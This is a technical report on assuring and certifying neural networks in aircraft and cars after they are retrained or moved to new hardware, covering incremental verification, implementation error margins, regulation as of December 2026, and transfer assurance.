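The argument for LM-10 is the strongest because a complete comparison tests every grid point. The argument for LM-04 depends on rounding, since the sweep does not test how the network would behave between grid points.

The case for LM-13 is weaker. If a sensor reports 7,000 feet when the true distance is 5,000, the system returns the correct advisory for 7,000 feet. No sweep can detect this error, because both distances are valid inputs. Developers would need evidence about the sensors and how the rest of the system handles their errors.

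IMP-11 also requires care in choosing the computer that runs the sweep. Two computers can round the same calculation differently, and if two advisories have almost equal scores, the difference can change which one is selected. A sweep on a workstation could therefore miss a disagreement that occurs on the aircraft's computer. Jia and Rinard point out that developers can avoid this by running the sweep on the target system or an accurate simulation of it.

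The mapping is the researchers' own, not a ruling by EASA. *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* (Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar argument about the earlier design with boxes, in a structured assurance case based on draft industry guidance.

### Why the method does not work for camera images

A sweep is possible only if the network has few inputs. HCAS has three inputs per network and VCAS has four. Even a 10-by-10-pixel black-and-white image has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 10³⁰. At a billion images per second, a sweep would take about 40 trillion years, and a real camera image has far more pixels and colors.

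There is no complete table to compare the network's answers with, so a faster computer would not solve the problem. The developers of the pedestrian detector could store every test image on which it fails, together with the right answer. This would correct the detector's answers for those exact images, but the camera would almost certainly never produce them again.

Rounding to the nearest stored image would not help either. In ACAS X, a small change in distance or direction usually leaves the right advisory unchanged, but in an image, a distant pedestrian may occupy only a few pixels, so the stored image with the most similar pixel values could show an empty road.

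Developers could still use a Safety Net for parts of a car that have only a few numerical inputs. For example, they could write a table of braking decisions for every combination of distance, speed and road condition, and compress the table with a network. The sweep would show that the network and its corrections follow the table, but it would not test whether the camera detects pedestrians.

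## Reusing a formal proof after the weights change

A sweep tests one input at a time, so it works only for a short list of inputs. Formal verification can cover every input in a continuous region, such as all brightness levels between two limits. The proof depends on the exact weights, so after retraining, developers have to run the verification program again, which can take days. Several methods use information from the first proof to speed up the second. A few can reuse parts of the old proof if the change in weights is small enough.

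### Branch and bound

Most exact verification programs use *branch and bound*. They calculate bounds on the output for a whole region of inputs. If the bounds are too wide to prove the property, the programs split the problem into parts and calculate bounds for each part.

Here is a small example adapted from Wei and Liu (2021), in *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates*. The network has one input, x, and two ReLU units:

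y = max(0, −2x) + max(0, x)

The developers want to prove that y stays between −2 and 12 for every x from −5 to 3.

1. **Bound the output.** The first unit gives 0 to 10 and the second gives 0 to 3, so y is between 0 and 13. This does not prove the property, because 13 is above the limit.
2. **Split the problem.** The program divides the inputs into −5 to −1 and −1 to 3.
3. **Bound each part.** In the first part, y is between 2 and 10. In the second, it is between 0 and 5. Both are within the limits, which completes the proof.

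The first upper bound was too high because the program added the two units' largest values, which no single x produces together. The true maximum is 10. If the program finds a real input that breaks the property, it stops and reports it as a *counterexample*.

Splitting the inputs works well for ACAS Xu networks, which choose maneuvers from a few measurements. An image has thousands of pixels, so programs usually split on a ReLU unit instead. In one case, the unit receives a negative value and outputs zero, and in the other, it passes its value on unchanged. The unit is linear in each case, which tightens the bounds. Twenty undecided units could lead to 2²⁰ cases, about a million, so the program needs a good rule for choosing which unit to split next.

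### Why the old proof does not cover the new weights

Suppose retraining changes the weight −2 in the example to −2.5. At x = −5, the output is now 12.5, which violates the property. The old proof still holds for the old network, but its bounds do not apply to the new one.

If the weight changes only to −2.1, the property still holds, but the developers need a new calculation to confirm it. If they start with the two parts from the old proof, the new bounds are 2.1 to 10.5 and 0 to 5.1, so two bounding steps are enough. Starting from scratch would take three, because the program would first try the whole range and fail again.

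### How IVAN uses the old search

*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) applied this idea to larger networks with a tool called IVAN. The paper explains the method using two small networks with the same architecture but different weights. Each has two inputs between 0 and 1 and four ReLU units, and the property to verify is that the output never falls below −14.

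The verification program records its splits of the first network as a tree. The root is the whole problem, and each split adds two branches. The finished tree has nine nodes, five of which are *leaves*, the final cases that the program proved. For the second network, the work depends on how much of this tree the program uses:

| Method | Bounding steps | New splits |
|---|---|---|
| Start from scratch | 9 | 4 |
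| Start from the five old leaves | 5 | 0 |
| Start from scratch, but split the most useful units first | 5 | 2 |
| IVAN: remove a poor split from the old tree, then start from its leaves | 3 | 0 |

IVAN judges a split by how much it raised the lower bound in each of the two new cases, using the smaller improvement. In the example, the first split hardly helped, so IVAN removes it, keeps the branches below one of its two cases and discards those below the other. Three leaves remain. If the program needs more splits, IVAN also prioritizes units that were useful in the first proof.

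Discarding branches is safe because every remaining split has both of its cases, so the leaves cover all the inputs. IVAN uses the new weights to recalculate the bounds for every leaf. If a leaf fails, it splits that leaf further or reports a counterexample. A poorly suited old tree can therefore slow the search but cannot produce a false proof, provided the bounding program is correct. For an auditor, the new bounds are the evidence, and the old tree only shows where the search began.

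### Speedups on image classifiers and ACAS Xu networks

Ugare and colleagues tested IVAN on five image classifiers and a set of ACAS Xu networks. For the classifiers, they checked whether the predicted class stayed the same when every pixel could change by a small amount, and compared IVAN with a standard branch-and-bound program that splits on ReLU units. For ACAS Xu, they checked standard properties and compared IVAN with RefineZono, which splits the inputs.

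The main changes reduced the weights to 16 or 8 bits, a common way to make a network smaller. A separate stress test randomly changed every weight by up to 2%, 5% or 10%. The table shows how many times faster IVAN was than redoing the proof from scratch, so a number below 1 means IVAN was slower. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits.

| Classifier | Units | 16-bit weights | 8-bit weights | 2% noise | 5% noise | 10% noise |
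|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 512 | 4.43 | 2.02 | 1.65 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 9,508 | 3.09 | 1.71 | 1.97 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| CIFAR-10, basic | 4,852 | 2.52 | 1.78 | 1.29 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 6,244 | 1.87 | 1.53 | 1.42 | 1.08 | 0.96 |
| CIFAR-10, deep | 6,756 | 3.21 | 1.25 | 1.32 | 1.06 | 1.05 |

Ugare and colleagues report mean speedups of 2.4 times for the classifiers and 3.8 times for ACAS Xu. These averages don't match the geometric means of their separate results for 16-bit and 8-bit weights. The ten classifier results have a geometric mean of about 2.2. The two ACAS Xu results, 9.5 times with 16-bit weights and 3.1 times with 8-bit weights, have a geometric mean of about 5.4.

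Most of the gain came from a few difficult problems. In the best case, IVAN cut a tree from 345 nodes to 28 and the time from 76 seconds to less than 2. Easy problems took about as long as before. The time saved can determine whether a difficult proof finishes. On the convolutional MNIST network with 8-bit weights, IVAN solved four problems that the standard program could not finish in time. When both programs can finish, saving a minute hardly matters to a team that retrains a network once a year.

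In the stress test, with 10% noise, IVAN was slower than starting from scratch on four of the five classifiers because the old splits no longer suited the new network.

### A limit on changes to the last layer

Ugare and colleagues also calculated how far the weights can move before the old tree might need more splits. Their result covers only changes to the last layer:

total weight change ≤ m / (c × h)

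The total weight change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The margin m is the smallest amount by which the old proof succeeded in any leaf. The size of the property's coefficients is c, and h is the largest possible size of the values entering the last layer.

Suppose the property is that the score for "pedestrian" stays above the score for "empty road". Then c is √2, or about 1.41. If m is 2 and h is 50, the limit is about 0.028. If retraining changed 100 weights equally, each could change by at most about 0.0028.

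Below this limit, the same tree is certain to prove the property for the new network. The calculation is enough to prove this, and running the program again would only confirm it. Above the limit, the property may still hold, but the developers have to check.

A tree with n leaves has 2n − 1 nodes, so if the new network needs the same tree, starting from the leaves saves at most about half of the bounding steps. IVAN has to prune the tree to save more.

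### Interval networks

Developers can also plan for later changes when they produce the first proof. An *interval network* replaces each weight with a range, and the verification program calculates bounds that hold for every combination of weights within those ranges.

In the earlier example, the developers could let the weight −2 vary from −2.1 to −1.9 and the weight 1 from 0.9 to 1.1. For x from −5 to −1, the output is then between 1.9 and 10.5. For x from −1 to 3, it is between 0 and 5.4. These bounds prove the property for every network with weights in those ranges. If retraining changes −2 to −2.1, the developers only have to check that the new weights are still in range.

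An auditor can follow this without any knowledge of verification, because it only requires comparing two lists of numbers. But the developers must choose the ranges carefully. If the first weight could vary from −2.5 to −1.5, the upper bound would be 12.5 and the proof would fail, even though most networks in that range satisfy the property. In a deep network, the extra width also builds up from layer to layer.

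If only the last layer changes, the old bounds for the earlier layers remain correct. The program can store them and recalculate only the last step.

Wei and Liu tested these methods on a network that predicts human movement and keeps learning during use. The network had four layers, with 100 units in each hidden layer. Each update changed a weight by at most about 0.0005, and the ranges allowed for changes up to five times that size. The table shows the average time and the share of the input region that the program proved safe.

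| Method | All layers change | Only the last layer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Start from scratch | 11.55 s, 93.7% | 11.40 s, 94.4% |
| Reuse the old splits | 3.90 s, 93.7% | 3.94 s, 93.7% |
| Reuse the splits and add an interval network | 0.43 s, 93.1% | 0.38 s, 93.7% |
| Reuse the splits and recalculate only the last layer | Not applicable | 0.47 s, 93.7% |
| Use all three methods | Not applicable | 0.12 s, 93.7% |

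The proof-reuse methods made verification up to about 94 times faster and hardly reduced the share of the region proved safe. Even verifying from scratch left about 6% of the region unproved, so a safety case would need other evidence for that part, or a longer search.

Wei and Liu build a new interval network in the background while the old one is still valid. In a car, the software would also need a rule for updates that move a weight out of its range before the new proof is ready. The simplest rule would be to keep using the old weights.

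### Incremental certification of smoothed classifiers

A smoothed classifier's certificate depends on how often it gives each answer on noisy copies of an image. Recalculating these frequencies after the network changes can take hours. In *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification*, Ugare, Suresh and colleagues (2023) instead measure how often the old and new networks disagree on the same noisy copies.

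Let ζ be an upper bound on the probability of disagreement. In the worst case, every disagreement takes a vote from the leading class and gives it to the runner-up. The new certified radius is therefore:

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA − ζ) − Φ⁻¹(pB + ζ))

As before, σ is the noise level, and pA and pB are the old network's probabilities for the two leading classes. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the old radius is 0.64. It shrinks as follows:

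| Bound on disagreement | New certified radius |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.61 |
| 10% | 0.42 |
| 40% or more | No certificate |

This saves time because a probability close to zero takes fewer samples to estimate than one near 50%. In one calculation, estimating a probability of 5% took 41,500 samples, while estimating 50% to the same accuracy took 216,900. With 8-bit weights, the average bound on disagreement was below 1%.

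For a CIFAR-10 classifier with 8-bit weights, the method cut the time to certify 500 images from 2.91 hours to 0.71. In one ImageNet comparison, it cut the time only from 27.8 hours to 22.5. For an ImageNet network with 20% of its weights removed, the method was sometimes slower than certifying from scratch.

Here the old samples are part of the new evidence, so the developers must keep the old network's answers and the random seeds that produced the noisy copies. They must also add the error probabilities of the old estimate and the disagreement estimate. If each has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the new certificate has up to a 0.2% chance of being wrong.

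### Methods from 2025 and 2026

*Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a tool called Olive. Like IVAN, Olive starts from the old tree, but it first checks the leaves most likely to contain a counterexample. These are the deepest leaves and those where the old bounds came closest to failing or failed by the most. In tests on 1,445 problems with 15 pruned or quantized networks, Olive was about as fast as IVAN when the property held and clearly faster when it did not, which could help developers reject a bad update early.

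Their choice of test networks also shows how small the changes need to be. They removed between 0.1% and 3% of the weights from their CIFAR-10 networks instead of quantizing the networks, which could have changed their behavior too much.

*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reuses more of the old proof but requires the weights to stay the same. Its method stores combinations of active and inactive units that cannot lead to a violation for any input in a region. These combinations cannot lead to a violation in a smaller part of that region either, so the program can skip them when it answers a narrower question about the same network. This made verification 1.35 times faster when searching for the largest safe disturbance around an image, and 1.92 times faster when splitting the inputs of a spacecraft docking problem.

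After retraining, a stored combination could lead to a violation, so skipping it might produce a false proof. The method suits developers who keep the base network and add a supervisor that narrows the network's input range. Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues (2022) developed *shared certificates*, which reuse bounds from one disturbance of an image to prove that the network resists others. These also need an unchanged network.

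Another approach is to prove that the old and new networks behave alike. *Revisiting Differential Verification* develops this approach for networks that have been pruned and retrained. Suppose the old proof shows that "pedestrian" always leads by at least 2 points in a region. If a second proof shows that every score changes by less than 1 point there, "pedestrian" must still lead in the new network. One such proof could carry over many properties already proved for the same region.

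### Which robustness and uncertainty changes fit

*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes incremental verification as a technique for networks with the same architecture and similar weights. Many changes made for robustness or uncertainty estimation fail at least one of these conditions.

Adversarial training can leave the architecture unchanged, so IVAN would run on the retrained network. But the training changes weights in every layer, and the stress test suggests that IVAN could then be slower than verifying the network from scratch. Ugare and colleagues did not test IVAN on this kind of change. Four of their five classifiers had already gone through robust training, but the only changes tested were quantization and random noise.

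Robust training may also make the old tree unnecessarily detailed. If fewer units can switch between on and off, the new network might need only a few splits, while the old tree makes the program check hundreds of leaves. IVAN can remove some splits, but it scores each one by its effect on the old network.

There may be no old proof to reuse. Developers often retrain a network because it failed the property, so the first search ended with a counterexample and may have left much of the tree unexplored. *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) presents a method for this case that first looks for another counterexample in the same part of the tree. If the method finds one, the developers learn quickly that retraining has not fixed the problem. Otherwise, it has to check the rest of the tree.

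Uncertainty methods raise different problems:

- **A new last layer.** A tree for the old architecture does not fit the new network as a whole. If the earlier layers stay frozen, their stored bounds still hold, but the developers must write and prove a property for the new output.
- **A deep ensemble.** The members start from different random weights, so a unit in one network usually has a different role from the unit in the same position in another. A tree from one member is therefore likely to be a poor guide to the others.
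- **Monte Carlo dropout.** Switching off a unit has the same effect as setting all its outgoing weights to zero. An interval network would need ranges that include zero for all these weights, which would probably make the bounds too wide.
- **Last-layer Laplace approximation.** An interval network could cover most of the random weights. But a bell curve has no end points, so some samples would fall outside any range. The developers would have to discard those samples or accept a proof that holds only with a stated probability.

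Incremental smoothing is also poorly suited to a network's first robustness change, because a base network without smoothing has no smoothed certificate to update. The method becomes useful later, for example when developers reduce the precision of a classifier they have already smoothed and certified.

IVAN is best suited to small edits, such as lower precision, light pruning or brief fine-tuning from the old weights. A team planning a larger change could still try IVAN while running a proof from scratch on a second computer, then use whichever proof finishes first.

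The record for the modified network should show which method the developers used, because the methods rely on different evidence:

| Method | What proves the property for the new weights | What the developers must keep |
|---|---|---|
| IVAN or Olive | New bounds for every leaf | New bounds and final tree; the old tree is optional |
| Interval network | Old proof and a check that every weight is in range | Old proof, ranges and new weights |
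| Recalculating the last layer | Old bounds for the frozen layers and new bounds for the last | Stored bounds and a check that the other layers are identical |
| Incremental smoothing | Old samples and the measured disagreement | Old answers, random seeds and both networks' versions |
| Proof that two networks behave alike | Old proof and the comparison | Both proofs and both networks' versions |

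### Whether the property matches the requirement

A new proof is evidence only for the requirement that its property represents. The developers of the pedestrian detector retrained it to cope with rain and a dirty lens. Proving the brightness property again would restore the evidence about brightness but provide none about rain. They would need a separate property for rain, and it is hard to describe every possible pattern of raindrops mathematically.

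Smoothing has the same problem. *Position* (2025), a paper on certified robustness and security, explains that smoothing certificates cover changes added to the pixel values. A slight camera tilt moves the whole image, which can change many pixels by far more than the certified radius.

A property can cover the right disturbance and still not address the safety requirement. Many robustness proofs, like smoothing certificates, show only that the network's answer stays the same, even if it is wrong. The property for the pedestrian detector should therefore specify the correct answer, and the record should link that property to the requirement on missed pedestrians.

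A property can also conflict with the specification, as Boniol and colleagues found for some published ACAS Xu properties. Developers who re-proved such a property after every update would be confirming behavior that differs from what the table requires.

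## Carrying evidence from the trained model to the aircraft

Developers usually train and test a network on large computers, using software such as Keras or PyTorch. An aircraft's computer has a different processor and runs different code, so it can give slightly different outputs even with the same weights. Developers can either repeat every test on the aircraft's computer or show that the differences are too small to affect the results. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for the second option, developed at Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA. The paper's criterion also helps distinguish a faithful copy of a network from a new one.

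### The W-shaped process

In ordinary aircraft software, engineers work down from requirements to code and then back up through tests, so diagrams of the process look like a V. A network needs a second V because developers verify it twice, once after training and once in its final form. EASA and Daedalean's *CoDANN II* (2021) sets out the resulting W, which the two organizations first described in 2020:

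1. Set the requirements for the machine-learning component.
2. Collect and check the data.
3. Plan the training.
4. Train the model.
5. Verify the trained model.
6. Implement the model on the target computer.
7. Verify the implemented model and integrate it with the rest of the system.
8. Check the data and the training independently.
9. Verify that the component meets its requirements.

The first V ends with step 5. The draft standard ED-324/ARP6983, which EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States are writing together, follows the same pattern. It covers the design of the network, but the code that runs the network still has to follow DO-178C.

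The W shows roughly which step the developers must return to after a change. If they only move the network to a new processor, they can start again at step 6. If they retrain it, they have to go back at least to step 3, or to step 2 if they also change the data.

### A description between training and code

Valot and colleagues distinguish three forms of the same network. The *training framework model* is the trained network as it runs in the training software. The *machine learning model description* is a file that lists every operation, the connections between them and the weights. The file leaves out the learning rate and the loss function, which matter only during training. The *target model* is the implemented network together with the processor, software and settings used to run it.

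Programmers can write code from the description without knowing how the developers trained the network, and an assessor can trace each function in the code to an operation in the description. This repairs the lower part of the traceability chain, but the upper part, from the requirements to the weights, is still missing.

A description can be more or less exact. Valot and colleagues define four levels, each of which adds to the one before:

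| Level | What it specifies | Example of what it settles |
|---|---|---|
| SL0 | Mathematical formulas | Which numbers to multiply and add |
| SL1 | Number formats | What happens when an 8-bit integer, which cannot exceed 127, has to store 127 + 1 |
| SL2 | Order of the individual calculations, and approximations for functions such as exponentials | Whether to calculate (a + b) + c or a + (b + c) |
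| SL3 | Use of the hardware, including rounding | Whether the processor rounds after a multiplication or only after the addition that follows |

The order matters because computers round results. In 16-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048, so (2,048 + 1) + 1 gives 2,048, while 2,048 + (1 + 1) gives 2,050. A network adds thousands of terms. If the target model matches the trained model at SL3, the two give identical outputs.

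Exact replication would let the developers carry over all their test results, but they would have to work out every calculation that the training software performs and repeat the work for each new version. Valot and colleagues instead export the network to ONNX, a widely used file format, and generate code from that file. ONNX roughly reaches SL0. Some of its definitions lack important details, and it doesn't specify what should happen when a result is too large for its number format. A working group is drafting a stricter version for safety-related uses.

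### How much the outputs may differ

The method allows small differences if the trained model meets its limits with room to spare. Let f(x) be the true answer for input x, f₁(x) the trained model's output and f₂(x) the target model's output. Suppose the requirement limits the largest error on the test samples to 0.10, and the trained model's largest error is 0.07. For any sample, the target model's error is at most the trained model's error plus the difference between the two models:

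|f₂(x) − f(x)| ≤ |f₁(x) − f(x)| + |f₂(x) − f₁(x)|

The first term on the right is at most 0.07. If the second is at most 0.03, the total cannot exceed 0.10. The *error margin* is therefore:

ε = limit − largest error of the trained model = 0.10 − 0.07 = 0.03

If the trained model's largest error were exactly 0.10, the margin would be zero, and the target model would have to match the trained model exactly on these samples to be sure of passing. The designers can also work backward. If they know the implementation will differ from the trained model by no more than 0.01, they can allow the trained model errors of up to 0.09.

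Other metrics need their own margins. *Bias* is the average error with its sign, so errors of +0.05 and −0.05 cancel out. The target model's bias equals the trained model's bias plus the average difference between the two models. If no difference exceeds ε, that average lies between −ε and +ε, which gives:

|bias of target model| ≤ |bias of trained model| + ε

ε = limit − |bias of trained model|

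Valot and colleagues derive the same inequality, but their printed formula for the margin subtracts the trained model's largest error instead of the magnitude of its bias. This must be a mistake. For one of their networks, the limit on bias is 0.03, the bias is −0.017 and the largest error is 0.55. The correct formula gives a margin of 0.013, close to the 0.012 in their results, while the printed formula gives −0.52, which no implementation could meet.

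For a classifier, the margin depends on how far the right class's score is ahead of the others. If each score can change by up to ε, that lead can shrink by up to 2ε. Suppose a pedestrian classifier is right on 97% of the test images and the requirement is 95%. If the right class leads by 0.02 or less on 1.2% of the images, an implementation with ε = 0.01 could misclassify all of those and still be right on 95.8%. Valot and colleagues calculate this worst case for several values of ε and pick the largest one that meets the requirement. For object detectors, they move the corners of each predicted box in the least favorable direction and recalculate how well it overlaps the true box.

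An implementation can therefore meet the accuracy requirement and still make new errors, in this example on up to 1.2% of the images. The record should list these errors, because a requirement on one class or one kind of weather may not allow them.

### Two helicopter networks

Valot and colleagues tried the method on two networks for helicopters. One estimates the aircraft's weight during flight from 16 successive measurements of each of 20 inputs. The other estimates the loads on the aircraft. They had 4,288 test samples for the first and 2,000 for the second.

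They calculated a margin for each metric and used the smallest. For both estimators, the smallest came from R², a score that compares the squared errors with the spread of the true values, where 1 is perfect. The weight estimator scored 0.841 against a minimum of 0.83, which gave a margin of 0.008. The load estimator scored 0.821 against a minimum of 0.80, which gave a margin of 0.015.

They then ran generated C code on the NXP T1042, a processor for embedded systems, and simulated various number formats on an ordinary server. The table shows the largest difference from the trained model and the published verdict:

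| Implementation | Weight estimator (margin 0.008) | Load estimator (margin 0.015) |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point on the T1042 | 0.0000007, pass | 0.0000007, pass |
| 16-bit floating point | 0.003, pass | 0.002, pass |
| bfloat16, a less precise 16-bit format | 0.02, fail | 0.01, fail |
| 16-bit integers | 0.0004, pass | 0.002, pass |
| 14-bit integers | 0.002, pass | 0.01, fail |
| 12-bit integers | 0.02, fail | 0.03, fail |
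| 10-bit integers | 0.03, fail | 0.1, fail |

Two of the verdicts on the load estimator look wrong, because 0.01 is less than 0.015. The printed differences may be truncated, since 0.018 truncated to two decimal places would also appear as 0.01.

A more serious problem is that the margins for R² are too wide. R² depends on the mean squared error, and the derivation assumes that this can grow by at most ε² + 2ε × |bias|. Take two samples with errors of +0.05 and −0.05, so that the bias is zero. If the implementation pushes each error outward by 0.01, the mean squared error rises from 0.0025 to 0.0036. That is an increase of 0.0011, but the formula allows for only 0.0001. The safe bound uses the average size of the errors instead of the bias:

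increase in mean squared error ≤ ε² + 2ε × (mean absolute error)

With the published figures, this reduces both margins to between 0.003 and 0.004. The 16-bit floating-point version of the weight estimator is then borderline. The other passes still hold, including the two on the T1042, where the differences are thousands of times smaller than the margin. The two puzzling fail results are correct under these smaller margins.

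None of the code generators the team considered could handle the weight estimator's main type of layer, so the team rebuilt the network by hand in Scade, a design tool for safety-critical software, and generated the code from that. They also had to adjust the exported ONNX files to suit the generators. Each of these steps could introduce a mistake, and Valot and colleagues note that someone has to review the result unless the tool is qualified. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) carries a weight estimator further through the second V and focuses on the handover from ED-324 to DO-178C.

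### A faithful implementation or a new model

By Valot and colleagues' definition, a faithful implementation must carry out the model description and stay within every limit that the trained model met. Moving the weight estimator to the T1042 satisfies both conditions. Most changes made for robustness or uncertainty estimation fail the first, and many also fail the second.

A network retrained for robustness has different weights, so it needs a new description and counts as a new model. Its output may also differ from the base network's by more than the margin, even if it is no less accurate. Suppose the true answer is 1.00, the base network gives 1.07 and the retrained network gives 0.95. The retrained network is more accurate, and its error of 0.05 is within the limit of 0.10, but it differs from the base network by 0.12, four times the margin of 0.03. Failing the margin test means only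 that the developers cannot reuse the old results and have to test the new network directly against the requirement.

The opposite case, in which a retrained network stays within the margin on every ordinary test sample, is more likely to mislead. The old conclusion about accuracy on those samples would still hold, but the comparison would not cover disturbed inputs, where the two networks differ most.

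An averaged ensemble can pass the numerical test if its members agree closely. Suppose it has five networks, including the base network. Its output then differs from the base network's by four-fifths of the average difference between the other four and the base network, so a margin of 0.03 allows an average difference of 0.0375. Members that close together would hardly ever disagree, which would make them nearly useless for estimating uncertainty. A useful ensemble is therefore likely to exceed the margin on some inputs. Even an ensemble that passed would contain four sets of weights that are not in the description, so its developers should take the average through the first V as a new model and write a description of it. They could then use the margin test to move the whole ensemble to the aircraft.

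Of the three, only an external wrapper can keep the old description. It doesn't change the network's output, so it adds no difference and uses none of the margin. The uncertainty estimate still needs its own requirements and tests. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides on the draft standard, defines a *machine learning constituent* as one or more models plus the data processing they need, which developers treat as a single unit for assurance. If the wrapper is part of that unit, adding it changes the unit and affects its documentation, even though the network stays the same.

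Moving a wrapped network to another processor can also raise the wrapper's uncertainty bounds. In the pedestrian detector's wrapper, the leaf for dry daylight had a bound of 0.3% because the network made no errors on that leaf's calibration images. If rounding on the car's processor makes one of those answers wrong, the bound rises to nearly 0.5%. That could violate an uncertainty requirement even though the network itself passes as a faithful implementation. The developers can avoid this by calibrating the wrapper on the target model's outputs.

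### What agreement on test samples leaves open

The margin test compares the two models on a finite list of inputs, and the models could differ by more on other inputs. If the 4,288 samples for the weight estimator were independent draws from real flights, finding no failures among them would show, with 95% confidence, that the difference exceeds the margin on at most about 0.07% of inputs. A system that produced one estimate per second could still exceed the margin two or three times an hour. Successive measurements from a flight also resemble each other, so the true bound is weaker.

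For the T1042, the differences are so small that a sudden jump past the margin is unlikely. However, some inputs could trigger behavior not seen in the samples, such as a number too large for its format, which is one reason to specify such cases in the description.

This comparison doesn't require true answers, so the developers can run both models on millions of unlabeled inputs, including rare combinations, and check only that the outputs agree. Three million independent inputs without a failure would reduce the bound from 0.07% to 0.0001%. Valot and colleagues suggest including a maximum probability of exceeding the margin in the description, and they leave a rigorous proof of the margin to future research. They also note that one of EASA's draft objectives limits the check to the test set, which they think may not be enough.

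Neither kind of sampling is enough to carry a formal proof over to the target model. For the pedestrian detector's brightness proof, the developers need a bound on the difference between the trained and target models' outputs across the whole range of brightness. With Safety Nets, developers don't need such a bound because they can run the target model on every input it will receive.

### The rules in December 2026

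Neither Europe nor North America seems to have a final aviation rule or standard written for machine learning yet. Developers can base their plans on two EASA documents and the joint standard.

EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, NPA 2025-07, on November 10, 2025, in response to the European Union's AI Act. The proposal focuses on systems that assist people or work alongside them, and EASA says it aims to create a framework that could later extend to other parts of aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to the comments. A second proposal will adapt the general requirements to individual areas of aviation. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* (Waller) places the rulemaking in a phase that runs until 2027.

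The second document is a concept paper, which EASA uses to test ideas before turning them into rules. EASA (2026) released a draft of the third issue in June and took comments until August 12. The draft adds reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), symbolic AI (reasoning from explicit rules and facts), and operations in which the human user is remote or absent. The rulemaking, however, builds on the second issue, from March 2024, according to EASA's terms of reference for the task, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*.

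In August 2025, after a first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, SAE International and EUROCAE were aiming to publish ED-324/ARP6983 in June 2026. EUROCAE (2026) still listed it as under development in its annual report that June, and Zietsman gives December 2026 as the new target. It appears to have still been unpublished at the start of December. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) heard a presentation of the draft at a technical meeting in August 2025. Once the standard is published, the FAA and EASA would still need to recognize it before developers could rely on it for approval.

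The first edition will cover only frozen models, meaning networks that learn from labeled examples before installation and do not change in use. It also stops at assurance level C on aviation's scale from A to E, which rules out functions whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. All the offline changes discussed so far could fall within this scope if developers finish them before installation. EUROCAE plans a separate report on reinforcement learning for June 2027, according to *WG-114*, its page for the responsible working group.

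The drafters accept that the old chain of traceability has a gap. SAE International and EUROCAE describe the low-level design that training produces as "not directly traceable to functional needs". EASA (2026) told Asia-Pacific regulators in September that the behavior of such systems "may be difficult to describe fully through flow-down of requirements". It asks instead for evidence about the data and the learning process, configuration control, and "a clear link to the aviation safety assessment". *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog summary of the June concept paper, reports that EASA treats a precise description of the operating conditions as a "proxy" for traceability, so developers would show that an output occurred under conditions the system was designed for. That is a much weaker link than a trace to a low-level requirement, because a system can fail under those conditions,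 as when a detector misses a pedestrian in perfect daylight.

The same documents deal with changes after approval only in general terms. EASA lists "change management" among the topics on which regulators need evidence, and warns that AI systems may be sensitive to model updates. SAE International and EUROCAE treat a deployed model as software that is "either correct and qualified" or "incorrect and not qualified". On that view, developers have to show that a retrained network qualifies, even if it is similar to the approved one.

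Developers can largely choose how to show this. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that no regulatory guidelines prescribe tools or methods for meeting EASA's objectives on the operating conditions and related concepts. *Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation* (2025) proposes extending the W-shaped process into a loop, in which developers use information from flights to re-evaluate the component and improve the next version. Each loop would produce another modified network, and the developers would have to decide again which parts of the old safety case still apply.

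## Reassessing part of a safety case after a change

After retraining a network, developers can repeat all the assurance work, or repeat part of it and justify leaving out the rest. According to *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2023), current practice requires a full reassessment and a new safety case because nobody can predict how even a small change in the training data will affect the network. The paper proposes *transfer assurance*, in which developers keep some parts of the safety case and reassess the others. The idea comes from transfer learning, in which developers *freeze* the weights in most of a trained network's layers and retrain the other layers on new data.

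### Monitors based on the safety case's assumptions

Transfer assurance has three stages:

1. **Initial development.** The developers build the network and its safety case with AMLAS. They then look through the assumptions, context and evidence in the safety case for conditions that would invalidate the argument if they changed. They design monitors for these conditions and record why they chose each one.
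2. **Change analysis.** A monitor raises a trigger, or a developer asks for a change. Experts judge how it affects the safety case, explain their judgment in a change impact report and choose a way to respond.
3. **Redevelopment.** If necessary, the developers retrain the network. They repeat the affected parts of AMLAS, update the safety case and the monitors, and put the new version into service.

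One example is an object classifier with an accuracy of 0.87. Its developers expect it to meet a certain class of object once every 10 hours. If that accuracy applies to these objects, the classifier gets one wrong about every 77 hours. If the objects became twice as common, it would get one wrong about every 38 hours, even though the network had not changed. A monitor can count how often the classifier reports the class and raise a trigger when the rate shifts.

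Retraining can disturb this monitor because the monitor counts the network's own outputs. A more sensitive network would report more objects on the same roads, which could set off a trigger even though the surroundings had not changed. The developers would need to remeasure the expected rate after each update.

A system in use rarely has the right answers to compare with, so Picardi and colleagues suggest indirect signs of trouble:

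- A crop-monitoring drone has a camera with six channels. If three of them give a certain answer, the developers might expect a fourth to agree 98% of the time. A drop in agreement suggests that the images have changed.
- A moisture sensor in a car measures fog, and the software looks up how accurate the road sign classifier was in similar fog during testing.
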